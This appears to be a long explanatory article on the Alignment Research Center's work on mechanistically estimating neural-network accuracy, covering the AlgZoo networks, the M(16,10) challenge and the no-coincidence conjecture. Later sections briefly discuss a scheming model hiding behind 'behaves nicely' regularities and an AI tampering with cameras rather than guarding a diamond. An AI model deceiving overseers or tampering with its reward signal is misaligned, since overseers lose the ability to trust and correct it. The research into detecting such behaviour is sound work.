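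ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights. In the handwritten version of M(2,2), for example, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of A and B and also swaps the two logits. The input (−3, −1) leads to the hidden state (2, 0) and the logits (2, −2), which are the results for (3, 1) with each pair swapped. We therefore only have to check the three regions where x₁ is positive.

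The task for three numbers has a similar symmetry. The second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, and it stays in the middle when all the signs are reversed. A network could reflect this by having pairs of neurons that swap roles. Checking that the weights match this pattern would take at most 16 comparisons for M(4,3) and would halve the number of regions left to examine. For M(2,2), the check would help little, because comparing the weights takes about as many checks as it saves.

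Training produces only approximate symmetries. An estimator that treats them as exact takes less computation but introduces an error, so its designer must choose how many to use. ARC's announcement doesn't list the symmetries. The full analysis is in two sets of notes, *Symmetric RNNs* by George Robinson and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models* by Jacob Hilton. Hilton's notes contain two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation.

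ARC compared the estimates with sampling on noisy copies of the network. This is a demanding test for a method based on symmetry, since random changes to the weights tend to break the symmetry. Sampling also takes very little compute on a network this small. One run takes 56 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take 56,000, and on the original network they would typically estimate the accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points.

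For M(4,3), ARC reports that it could "roughly match" sampling. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than for M(2,2). ARC therefore had a large advantage over sampling on M(2,2), which has ten weights, but not on M(4,3), which has 32. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but this change is the opposite of what ARC hopes to see in networks with more structure.

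ARC also used the analysis to build a better network by hand for sequences of three numbers, after correspondence with Michael Sklar. Its accuracy is 99.99%, so it makes about 150 times fewer mistakes than the trained network. This is good evidence that the researchers understood what the trained network was approximating, but it doesn't explain the trained network's mistakes, which the estimate has to account for. Somebody who knew only the ideal algorithm would predict an accuracy of 100% and be off by 1.5 percentage points. Sampling typically gives a smaller error than that after about 66 runs.

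## The 432-parameter network that remains unexplained

After M(4,3), which has 32 weights, the next network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put substantial effort into was M(16,10), which has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons. It reads ten numbers and finds the position of the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC has worked out what a few of the neurons do, but it can't calculate the accuracy from the weights as efficiently as sampling can estimate it. In January 2026, ARC challenged other researchers to try.

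### The AlgZoo collection

Each of AlgZoo's four families of networks learned a different task. Three tasks use lists of numbers: finding the position of the second-largest number, finding the position of the median, and finding the median itself. The fourth is called longest cycle, where a cycle is a chain of links that leads back to its start. The largest network has 1,408 parameters, which take up less than 6 kilobytes at 32 bits each. GPT-2 XL, the early language model whose neurons Cammarata examined, has about a million times as many parameters.

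ARC released AlgZoo during a debate between "pragmatic" interpretability researchers, who look for partial insights they can use now, and "ambitious" ones, who hope to understand networks completely. ARC thinks the ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on small parts of enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Exceptions include work on modular addition, groups, and networks that check whether brackets balance. But ARC doesn't think the field is close to understanding the AlgZoo networks by ARC's standard.

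ARC suspects that people have neglected such small networks partly because they are confused about what would count as an explanation. It thinks researchers will probably have to find models with a few hundred parameters "pretty easy" to understand before they can understand one with billions. ARC hopes that AlgZoo will either help them reach that point or show them how far they have to go.

The second-largest-number task also avoids two of the difficulties in ARC's larger plan, because researchers know the input distribution exactly and nobody can dispute which answer is right. The difficulty of explaining M(16,10) must therefore come from the network itself.

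Zihao Chen trained M(16,10) and was the first to analyze it. He did this before ARC standardized its code, so ARC treats the network as separate from the official collection. AlgZoo also contains networks of the same design that ARC trained later. ARC hasn't analyzed them but expects them to be fairly similar to M(16,10).

### A running maximum in two neurons

M(16,10) has too many possible regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for individual neurons whose activations have a simple meaning. It first rescaled the neurons, as it had for M(2,2), and then noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. If we round their weights to whole numbers, each step changes them to

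N2 = ReLU(old N2 + old N4)

N4 = ReLU(xₜ − old N2 − old N4),

where xₜ is the input at step t.

Together, N2 and N4 track the largest input so far. Let Rₜ be the largest of 0 and the first t inputs. After step t, N2 is approximately Rₜ₋₁, the previous maximum, and N4 is approximately Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁, the amount by which the newest input raised the maximum.

We can prove this by induction for the rounded weights. Both neurons start at 0, and so does R. Now suppose that N2 and N4 add up to Rₜ₋₁ just before step t. The first formula then sets N2 to Rₜ₋₁, which the ReLU leaves alone because it is never negative. The second sets N4 to ReLU(xₜ − Rₜ₋₁). To simplify this, ARC uses the identity

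ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Both sides equal a − b if a is larger, and 0 if it isn't. With xₜ as a and Rₜ₋₁ as b, N4 becomes max(xₜ, Rₜ₋₁) − Rₜ₋₁, which is Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁. The two neurons add up to Rₜ, so the same argument applies at the next step.

### Maxima that leave one input out

Neurons 6 and 7 take their input almost entirely from neurons 2 and 4:

N6 = ReLU(old N2 − xₜ)

N7 = ReLU(old N2 + old N4 − xₜ).

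Before step t, N2 and N4 add up to Rₜ₋₁, so by the same identity N7 becomes Rₜ − xₜ, the running maximum minus the newest input. But N2 alone holds only Rₜ₋₂, so N6 becomes max(Rₜ₋₂, xₜ) − xₜ. This maximum covers every input so far except xₜ₋₁.

Neuron 1 uses all four of the others:

N1 = ReLU(old N2 + old N4 + old N6 − old N7 − xₜ).

Before step t, N6 and N7 each equal a maximum minus xₜ₋₁, but the maximum in N6 leaves out xₜ₋₂. Subtracting N7 from N6 cancels xₜ₋₁ and leaves the maximum without xₜ₋₂ minus the full maximum Rₜ₋₁. Adding N2 and N4 puts Rₜ₋₁ back, so N1 equals the maximum of every input except xₜ₋₂, minus xₜ.

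For the inputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 1.5, the five neurons take these values:

| Step | Input | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

After the last step, we can add the newest input, 1.5, back to N7, N6 and N1. N7 gives 2, the overall maximum. N6 also gives 2, so leaving out the third input doesn't change the maximum. N1 gives 1.5, so leaving out the second input lowers the maximum to 1.5.

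If removing an input lowers the maximum, that input was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest number. So the second input was the largest, and the second-largest number is 1.5. In the full network, after all ten steps, N2 leaves out the tenth input, N6 the ninth and N1 the eighth. These five neurons therefore provide three of the ten leave-one-out maxima.

### A better network, built by hand

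ARC extended the pattern to all ten inputs and hand-built a network that uses the ten leave-one-out maxima. It has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate, so it makes about a fifth as many mistakes as the trained network.

The leave-one-out maxima alone don't determine the answer, though. The sequences (3, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 2, 0) both have the maxima 2, 3, 3 and 3, but the right answer is the second position for one and the third for the other. A network that uses these maxima also has to record where the second-largest number was.

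The maxima also treat negative numbers as zero. If fewer than two of the ten inputs are positive, the second-largest number is negative and none of the maxima can equal it. This happens in 11 of 1,024 sequences (1.1%) and may account for most of the handcrafted network's mistakes.

### Why this is not yet an explanation

The five neurons in M(16,10) each have a short formula because many of their weights are close to zero. Most of the other 11 have substantial connections to many neurons, so their formulas would be long and hard to simplify.

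The handcrafted network doesn't help much with these 11. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handcrafted one. A one-to-one match is impossible because the handcrafted network has 22 neurons and the trained network has 16. The trained network may handle the earlier inputs in a completely different way.

ARC also hasn't calculated the error from rounding the weights. This error can build up, because the running maximum passes through the same weights at every step. Suppose the weights from N2 and N4 to N2 were 1.02 instead of 1. If the largest number came first, the network would multiply it by 1.02 nine times, making it about 20% too large. The largest of ten standard Gaussians averages 1.54 and the second-largest 1.00, so a 20% error in the largest would be more than half the typical gap between them. ARC reports that the errors matter more for the more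 complex neurons, which depend on other approximate neurons.

ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it hasn't led to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC expects that getting one would require combining this kind of analysis with the method it used on the two smaller networks, which was to exploit symmetries and then check the remaining cases. An algorithm would also have to do most of this work.

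### What sampling costs

Sampling needs none of this analysis. Each step takes 256 multiplications for the connections between hidden neurons and 16 for the new input. Ten steps take 2,720 and the logits another 160, for a total of 2,880 per run (a little less if we skip the connections in the first step, when every activation is still 0). The score on one random sequence has a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, which gives these typical errors:

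| Runs | Multiplications | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 million | 0.67 points |
| 10,000 | 29 million | 0.21 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 billion | 0.02 points |

An ordinary laptop can run even the last row's computation in seconds. A mechanistic method therefore has to get within about 0.21 percentage points using 29 million multiplications, or within 0.67 points using a tenth as many.

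The handcrafted network's 99% would be a poor estimate by this standard, since sampling typically gets closer after about 33 runs.

General-purpose methods use up their compute budget quickly. Suppose an estimator tracked the covariances of the 16 neurons, as cumulant propagation does with K = 2. Applying the weights to the covariance matrix would take about 8,200 multiplications per step, or 82,000 in all. A sampler could run the network 28 times with that much computation, and would typically get within four points. The estimator would also have to track how the logits are related to the inputs, because whether an answer is right depends on both.

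### The challenge

ARC's challenge is to design a mechanistic method for estimating the accuracy of M(16,10) that matches the mean squared error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. To rule out a program that just prints 0.953, ARC suggests measuring the error on noisy copies of the network, as it did for M(4,3).

Suppose the noisy copies have an average accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A program that always answers 80% will typically be off by 10 points, and sampling can match that with about 15 runs per copy. To match a sampler that uses more runs, a method has to work out from the weights how much the noise has damaged each copy.

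AlgZoo also includes five more networks with the same design as M(16,10), trained from different random starting points, and ARC says a good method should work well on those too. This would rule out a method that relies on, for example, the roles of neurons 2 and 4 in Chen's network, unless it could find the corresponding neurons in the other networks by itself.

### A formula for four neurons

Two readers posted analyses of M(16,10) in the comments below the Alignment Research Center's announcement. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and looked at what each receives from the previous hidden state before the new input is added. This turned out to be close to

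a × (largest input so far) + b × (second-largest so far, or 0 if that is negative),

where a and b depend on the neuron and on how many steps ago the largest input arrived. The formula had an R² of 0.992, meaning that it accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though this fell to about 95% for some subsets of the data.

The result fits ARC's derivation well. Neuron 7 should receive the running maximum no matter when the largest input arrived, so its *a* should always be 1 and its *b* always 0. Neuron 6 receives the maximum of all inputs except the latest, so its *a* should be 0 and its *b* 1 if the latest input is the largest so far, and its *a* should be 1 and its *b* 0 otherwise. Neuron 1 should make the same switch one step later. The analysis also covers neuron 8, which ARC's derivation doesn't.

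The commenter called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. It covers only part of how the weights produce the pattern and leaves out most of the other neurons. It also doesn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which it must output. The high R² comes from running the network, so by ARC's rule it can't be part of a mechanistic estimate.

### Rotating phases

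The other commenter tried to describe the whole circuit. Disabling almost any neuron badly reduced the accuracy, so the network seems to use all 16, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to explain it with a few isolated neurons. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100% and made the mechanism much easier to see.

With only two inputs left, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step. Its angle depends on how long ago an input arrived, and the output weights convert this angle into a position. The network must also distinguish the larger input from the smaller. The commenter found that the hidden state shifts depending on which came first, by about a quarter of the size of the main pattern. This shift lowers the logit for the largest number's position and raises the one for the second-largest.

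Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's announcement, asked whether the commenter could turn this account into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. He thought the account seemed close, but said the estimate would require deducing things like correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

The commenter then looked at which ReLUs are active at each step and found that the pattern is fairly stable after a large input arrives. Once we fix the pattern, every step is linear, so we can multiply the remaining steps into a single matrix. There are 90 of these matrices, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits. When it comes second, a single direction accounts for 87–93%.

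Ninety cases would be far fewer than the 4 × 10³¹ regions that M(16,10) could have in principle. However, this calculation includes only the two largest inputs, and with only those two the network is always right. An estimate based on it would be about 100%, which is 4.7 points too high. The mistakes must come from the effect of the other eight inputs, so an accurate estimate has to include them. The commenter also wasn't sure that the work had followed Hilton's brief.

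### A claimed solution

A much bolder claim appeared in August 2026 in the comments on *Returning to ARC*. A contestant from the White-Box Estimation Challenge posted a description of a tool they had built, called ATLAS. The description was written by Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's language models. According to the description, ATLAS computes the accuracy of AlgZoo networks exactly from their weights and uses sampling only as a check. The description gives an error rate of 1 in 12,915 for M(2,2) and an accuracy of 98.455% for M(4,3), both matching ARC's figures.

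According to the description, M(16,10) makes mistakes only when two numbers adjacent in the ranking are too close to separate. Ten numbers have nine adjacent pairs, and ATLAS adds up the errors from all nine. The resulting accuracy is 0.953019, and sampling reportedly gives exactly the same figure.

This perfect agreement is a reason for doubt, because an estimate from random samples has a random error. Reducing that error to one in a million would take about 45 billion runs of the network. More likely, both figures come from the same set of sampled inputs. In that case ATLAS would be sorting the network's observed mistakes into nine groups, which may be informative but doesn't predict how many mistakes the network makes.

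Even if the calculation is exact, it may not meet the challenge. The description doesn't compare its error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation, or report results on noisy copies of the network. The code was private when the comment appeared, but the commenter offered to show it to ARC. ARC hasn't publicly confirmed the result.

The challenge therefore still appears to be open in October 2026, and ARC hasn't announced a solution on its blog. When it announced its contest on random networks, ARC wrote that estimation for trained ones is challenging "even for tiny models". In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, it said it can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". This is hard to reconcile with its claim to have fully understood M(2,2), unless it meant methods that could scale up rather than analysis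 by hand. In the same comment, ARC said it is trying to develop such methods.

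## Finding explanations for trained networks

A method that works for random weights can fail badly on trained ones. Suppose a network's output adds up the activations of 10,000 neurons, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and an estimator omits a term of 0.001 from each activation. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the estimate is typically off by about 0.1, but if training has made all the signs positive, the errors add up and the estimate is off by 10.

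An estimator for random networks can ignore such arrangements, because they almost never arise by chance and so barely affect its average error. But training selects for unusual weights. An estimator for a trained network therefore needs information about what makes the weights unusual, which ARC supplies as an extra input called the explanation.

Some cases fall in between. The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than random MLPs, because they use the same weights at every step and interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance. It also doesn't know whether half-spaces would need an explanation if a learning algorithm had chosen them.

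### Building the explanation during training

ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle limits how long the search for an explanation may take. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the choice of training examples. An explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), within the limit

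Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The estimator G then has to match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts:

E_(c,s)[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M(T(s), c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_(c,s)[Var_x[M(T(s), c, x)]].

Because E has the same seed as T, it can follow every step of training and add to the explanation as structure enters the weights. ARC conjectures that such an E exists for every T and expects the same to be true under other limits, such as on memory.

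An estimator can have a low average error across seeds and still fail badly on some of them. Suppose that on one training run in 1,000 its squared error equals the variance of the network's output, and on all the others its error is zero. On average, it does as well as a sampler with 1,000 inputs. A developer who trains a single very large model wouldn't know whether the estimator had failed on that model.

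The conjecture also allows a different E for each training method T, so a company that changed its method might need a new E. E has to run from the start of training. Companies often build a new model by training an old one further, and Matolcsi's understanding was that this could be fatal to ARC's plan if nobody had built an explanation during the original training. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

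### What finished weights can hide

If we see only the product of two large primes, we may never find its factors, though we would know them if we had watched somebody do the multiplication. Winer thinks something similar could be true of networks.

His argument comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs a piece of scrambled code came from, if both are the same size and compute the same function. If a network's algorithm were hidden this well in its weights, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record the structure as training creates it. Nobody has shown that ordinary training hides algorithms this way, but ARC wants a method that would still work if it did.

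It's less clear what the record should look like. Winer's best guess, in his account for the Alignment Research Center, is some form of compression. For example, 1,000 coin tosses with about 900 heads are extremely unlikely under an estimator that assumes a fair coin, but typical once the estimator includes the coin's 90% chance of heads. An exact description of the tosses takes about 470 bits, but almost all of these record which tosses came up tails. The useful part, the 90%, takes only a few bits. Computer scientists call the length of the useful part the "sophistication" of the data.

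ARC would like to describe a network's weights in the same way, as a typical draw from an unusual distribution. The methods for random networks might then work with this new distribution in place of the old one.

The best description of a network may be close to a description of its training. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would determine all its weights. But this program would be useless as an explanation, because it would take as long to run as the original training. He suggests that an explanation might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last and quicker to run. He describes many of these thoughts as half-baked.

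### The no-coincidence principle

Searching for an explanation makes sense only if one exists. ARC is confident that one does because of what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

The history of prime numbers offers some support. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. There are 87 primes up to 1,000 with remainder 3 and only 80 with remainder 1, although one might expect the two kinds to be equally common. Primes with remainder 3 usually stay ahead in longer lists too. Mathematicians have a good informal explanation for this imbalance, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

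A harder case is the Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians believe that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such tables with 100 rows is about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, yet people have constructed some. By the no-coincidence principle, there should be a reason why they exist at all these sizes. Matolcsi reports that ARC looked for a simple explanation and failed to find one. ARC is now more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or a simple explanation remains undiscovered, which he considers an awkward basis for a plan to align AI.

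Under the principle, a coincidence needs a reason only if it is much less likely than the length of its description would allow. Hilton explains that 10 bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each ought to happen 1% of the time, we should expect about ten of them to happen, and none of those ten needs a reason.

### A circuit that always misses

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman proposed a version of the principle that mathematicians could prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. The strings have 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

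For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of having none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have none, but for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ones.

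Neyman conjectures that every circuit with this property has a reason that an algorithm can check. More precisely, there is a verifier V that receives a circuit and an explanation π, runs in polynomial time (no more than a fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, V accepts some π of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

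If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean every puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt. Neyman's version allows mistakes on 1% of random circuits, and some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n at random, so that only those 2n bits matter. They have 2ⁿ settings that end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of leading to another such setting. On average one of them does, but in about 37% of such circuits none do. V has to accept these circuits even though they have the property only by chance, so it will probably also accept similar circuits that lack it.

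ARC needed several attempts to find a statement that wasn't trivial. In an early version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output on nearly every input, so this isn't a coincidence, and V could also check it well enough by running the circuit on a few inputs.

Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because we can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. In *refuting NCP*, a skeptic argues that the principle should hold for many "squishy", roughly compressible systems for trivial reasons, but not in general.

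*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. An ARC researcher commented on this result that a stronger assumption might make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. That would be a good reason to doubt the conjecture, though the researcher thought it unlikely that anyone could easily show this.

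ARC says it may lose faith that networks can be explained and change its research direction if the conjecture is false. Even if the conjecture is true, networks could still be hard to explain, because it concerns circuits and doesn't limit the time needed to find π.

### Networks that behave like random functions

To state the conjecture for neural networks, we need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise we can't tell which behavior would be a coincidence. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out when very wide networks have this property.

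A deep random ReLU network responds almost identically to very different inputs. If two inputs are uncorrelated at the first layer, the correlation between their activations rises to about 0.32 at the next layer, then 0.49, then 0.60, and it approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. This happens because a ReLU's average output is positive. If we subtract this average, about 0.399, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 at the next layer and 0.36 at the one after that, and it eventually disappears. Dunbar and Aaronson show, using an approximation for wide networks, that correlations disappear with a nonlinear activation function exactly when the function's average over a standard Gaussian is zero. The tanh function meets this condition without adjustment.

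They then propose a conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. It has the same form as Neyman's, but the coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an output in which all n numbers are negative.

As stated, however, this doesn't seem much of a coincidence. Each output number is negative half of the time, so an input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all n of them negative. With 2ⁿ inputs, we expect one such input, and about 37% of networks will have none. The verifier would have to accept all of these networks, so it couldn't reject 99% of random networks. Asking for only half of the n numbers to be negative would probably repair the conjecture, because we would then expect 2ⁿᐟ² such inputs.

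Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They note that the outputs of reversible circuits are much closer to independent than those of their networks, which might need to be exponentially wide to come as close. Their work provides a baseline for judging what is surprising in a network, but no evidence that surprising networks have explanations.

### One trained layer

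ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network used an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and training changes only the second. The network computes a weighted sum f(x) of its hidden activations and applies an activation function to the result. The task is to estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs.

ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here. The method relies on high-order cumulants being small, and training can produce weights that make them large. Suppose training makes f(x) approximate x₁² − 1, where x₁ is the first input. Then f has mean 0 and variance 2, but its third and fourth cumulants are 8 and 48, whereas a Gaussian's are both zero. If the final activation function is a ReLU, the true average output is 0.484. An estimator that kept only the mean and variance, and so treated f as Gaussian, would give 0.564, which is 17%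 too high.

ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial and writes its coefficients in tables, one for each degree. ARC named these tables after the Hebrew letter shin. With n₀ inputs, the table for degree d has n₀ᵈ entries. The cumulants of f follow from these tables. For example, if f has only terms of degree 2, there is a single square table A, the variance is 2 tr(A²), and the third cumulant is 8 tr(A³), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. When f has terms of several degrees, there are many more ways to combine the tables, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum.

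The explanation consists of the tables, and it is allowed to be about as long as the list of trained weights, which has one number for each hidden neuron. With ten inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tables for degrees 1 to 5 contain 111,110 numbers, so they fit easily. With 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the table for degree 2 alone would be ten times too large. The method therefore depends on the hidden layer being so wide that the function it computes is simpler to write down than its weights.

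ARC believes an algorithm could learn the tables alongside training. This is plausible because in a very wide random layer, how each training step changes f depends mostly on the training example and very little on the individual random weights.

The unsolved part is adding up the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to use brute force. Otherwise the estimator has to identify which terms are negligible and calculate the rest efficiently. By 2025, ARC had made "substantial partial progress" on this. It thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity, but might also do better on typical networks than the worst-case theory guarantees.

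Even a complete solution would not cover networks with more layers, networks in which training changes every layer, or inputs that aren't Gaussian. ARC probably didn't have a complete solution when Winer wrote his account in 2026, since he says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag".

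### "Obama" after "Barack"

In these examples, a mathematical formula defines the inputs. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which raises a problem that Matolcsi came to regard as the most likely point of failure for ARC's project. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because a man of that name became president. Studying GPT-2's weights won't reveal why he became president, because the causes lie in American politics. Matolcsi calls such a fact an empirical regularity, which the explanation should take as given.

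But if we let an explanation take some facts as given, we might let it take too many. It could include "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as one more unexplained regularity in the data, and we would learn nothing about whether the model was scheming. Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which facts can go unexplained. An ARC researcher first replied that a theory of explanations would be valuable even without an answer, but after talking to colleagues agreed that any realistic use in alignment would have to address the question.

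A researcher who had recently rejoined ARC, almost certainly Christiano, who returned that year, gave a bolder answer in a 2026 comment. He writes that ARC used to think some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, would count as regularities that need no explanation. This was worrying because a model's honesty might then need no explanation either. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. If losing its queen makes a chess network 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to calculate that figure from the two players' programs more accurately than by playing a number of games.

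Only facts about the data may go unexplained, and ARC prefers these to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, and a small part of the model's weights represents it. "Model M always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as M itself. It could be a fact about the data if somebody had run M on every example and removed the ones where it misbehaved, but no sensible learning algorithm would arrive at that hypothesis.

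This is a clearer standard than ARC had before, because it replaces a distinction between two kinds of fact with a preference for simple ones. It works only if a model's internal machinery can be separated from what the model has learned about the world. Christiano accepts that sometimes there is nothing to separate. For example, if a network has memorized the values of a random function, the shortest explanation is the list of values. He expects models that plan, remember and draw inferences to be different, and points out that a model must do such internal work to be misaligned.

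### Apples and the Moon

Matolcsi also objects that the search for explanations may take too much computation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But if ARC rewards such explanations, the search may use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's laws. Searching only for explanations of the model's own thinking wouldn't help much, because human minds are full of quirks that psychologists could study forever, and the same may be true of AI minds.

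One defender of the agenda replied that training already solves this problem. Gradient descent somehow settles which facts a network memorizes and which it derives from a general rule, without anyone specifying how. With the right measure of quality, a search for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi wasn't convinced, because a model can perform well without an explanation of its own scheming, so training offers no guidance on how to find one. The search would have to explain scheming reliably while ignoring countless other things that are equally irrelevant to performance.

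By 2026 ARC thought it no longer needed to allocate effort this way, because it now wanted a single explanation of all the learned structure. ARC left unstructured details, such as the 1,024 unpredictable cases in its example circuit, for the estimator to handle with its computing budget.

The question of effort returns for facts about the data, where ARC still has to choose what to model. Christiano proposes learning roughly the same facts as the model did. The model learned them because they reduced its loss, so learning everything about the environment needed to predict the loss should cover them all. In Matolcsi's example, this suggests keeping apples and the Moon separate, as the model does. But ARC also prefers simple facts, and one law of gravity is simpler than a list of its effects, so it isn't clear what would prevent a search for the law.

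The new plan also requires explaining more. Language models spend most of their training learning to predict the next token in a huge variety of text. Matolcsi already found it "very daunting" to build an explanation of this that would carry over to everything the model does later. Christiano agrees that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious, and says they move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

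### Behavior that depends on the outside world

A model's success may also depend on things outside it, such as a working Python interpreter to run its code, the websites it searches, or the people it asks for help. ARC's standard that an estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows" doesn't solve this problem, because the explanation might show only why the model expects to succeed, while ARC wanted to explain why it does succeed.

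In 2026 Christiano proposed treating these dependencies as facts about the environment, such as "when I type an expression into the calculator, the answer is right". An algorithm would learn these facts by making predictions, much as the model learns. The estimator would then take the facts as given and calculate the model's behavior mechanistically.

To learn about real inputs from a limited number of samples, the estimator needs a prior idea of what their distribution might look like. Winer's simple case is a Gaussian with an unknown mean. He also mentions the outputs of an image generator with unknown weights, and thinks mechanistic methods can often beat sampling there too. He says this area has gone from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of technical questions it hasn't got around to.

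Other agents are harder to account for than tools. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, and he doesn't need to know where the food comes from. An explanation of an AI's success will need steps like this. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the AI's behavior whether it honestly guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The problem is worse if the AI builds another AI to do the job.

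Christiano agrees that even an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, just as it might fail at any other task. ARC would offer the same help to AI researchers as to human ones, but its plan can't guarantee that all future systems will be aligned.

In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls that within minutes of hearing about ARC's research, outsiders would ask questions he couldn't answer, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behavior, or even what kind of mathematical object the argument would be. He puts the full agenda's chance of success at about 0%, while his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%.

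Matolcsi and Christiano both see networks that perform purely mathematical tasks as the next test. Matolcsi worries that these tasks avoid his main objection, but says he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks trained on different tasks. Christiano thinks explaining such networks is the hard part, and that once ARC can do that, it could quickly test its ideas about real data. He writes that if ARC fails on the mathematical tasks, it won't be able to blame empirical regularities.

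## Whether failure on small networks matters for large ones

The number of weights is only one of the things that make a network hard to explain, and in some ways small networks are harder than large ones. So even if nobody can efficiently calculate the accuracy of M(16,10) from its 432 weights, the same may still be possible for the language models that ARC ultimately wants to analyze, which have billions of weights.

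### The prerequisite argument

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, and concludes that fully understanding AlgZoo's networks is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models. We can break this argument into four steps:

1. A full explanation of a language model covers everything the model has learned to do.
2. A language model can find the second-largest of ten numbers.
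3. The full explanation therefore covers how the model does this.
4. Anyone who can explain this in a language model should be able to explain it in a network with 432 weights.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the two networks may solve the problem differently, and an explanation of one method might not help explain the other. A language model reads the numbers as digits and can write out its comparisons one at a time before it answers, while M(16,10) has to do everything with 16 activations.

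The inference from small networks to large ones is more convincing for a general method. ARC wants an algorithm that can explain any network, and such an algorithm would have to work on M(16,10) too. But an algorithm that worked only on wide networks, as cumulant propagation does, might succeed on a language model and still fail on M(16,10).

The argument also covers only failure, because success on a small network wouldn't show that anyone can explain a large one. For example, ARC explained M(2,2) by checking six regions, but that method was no use for M(16,10). The argument doesn't apply to people who want only a partial understanding of language models either.

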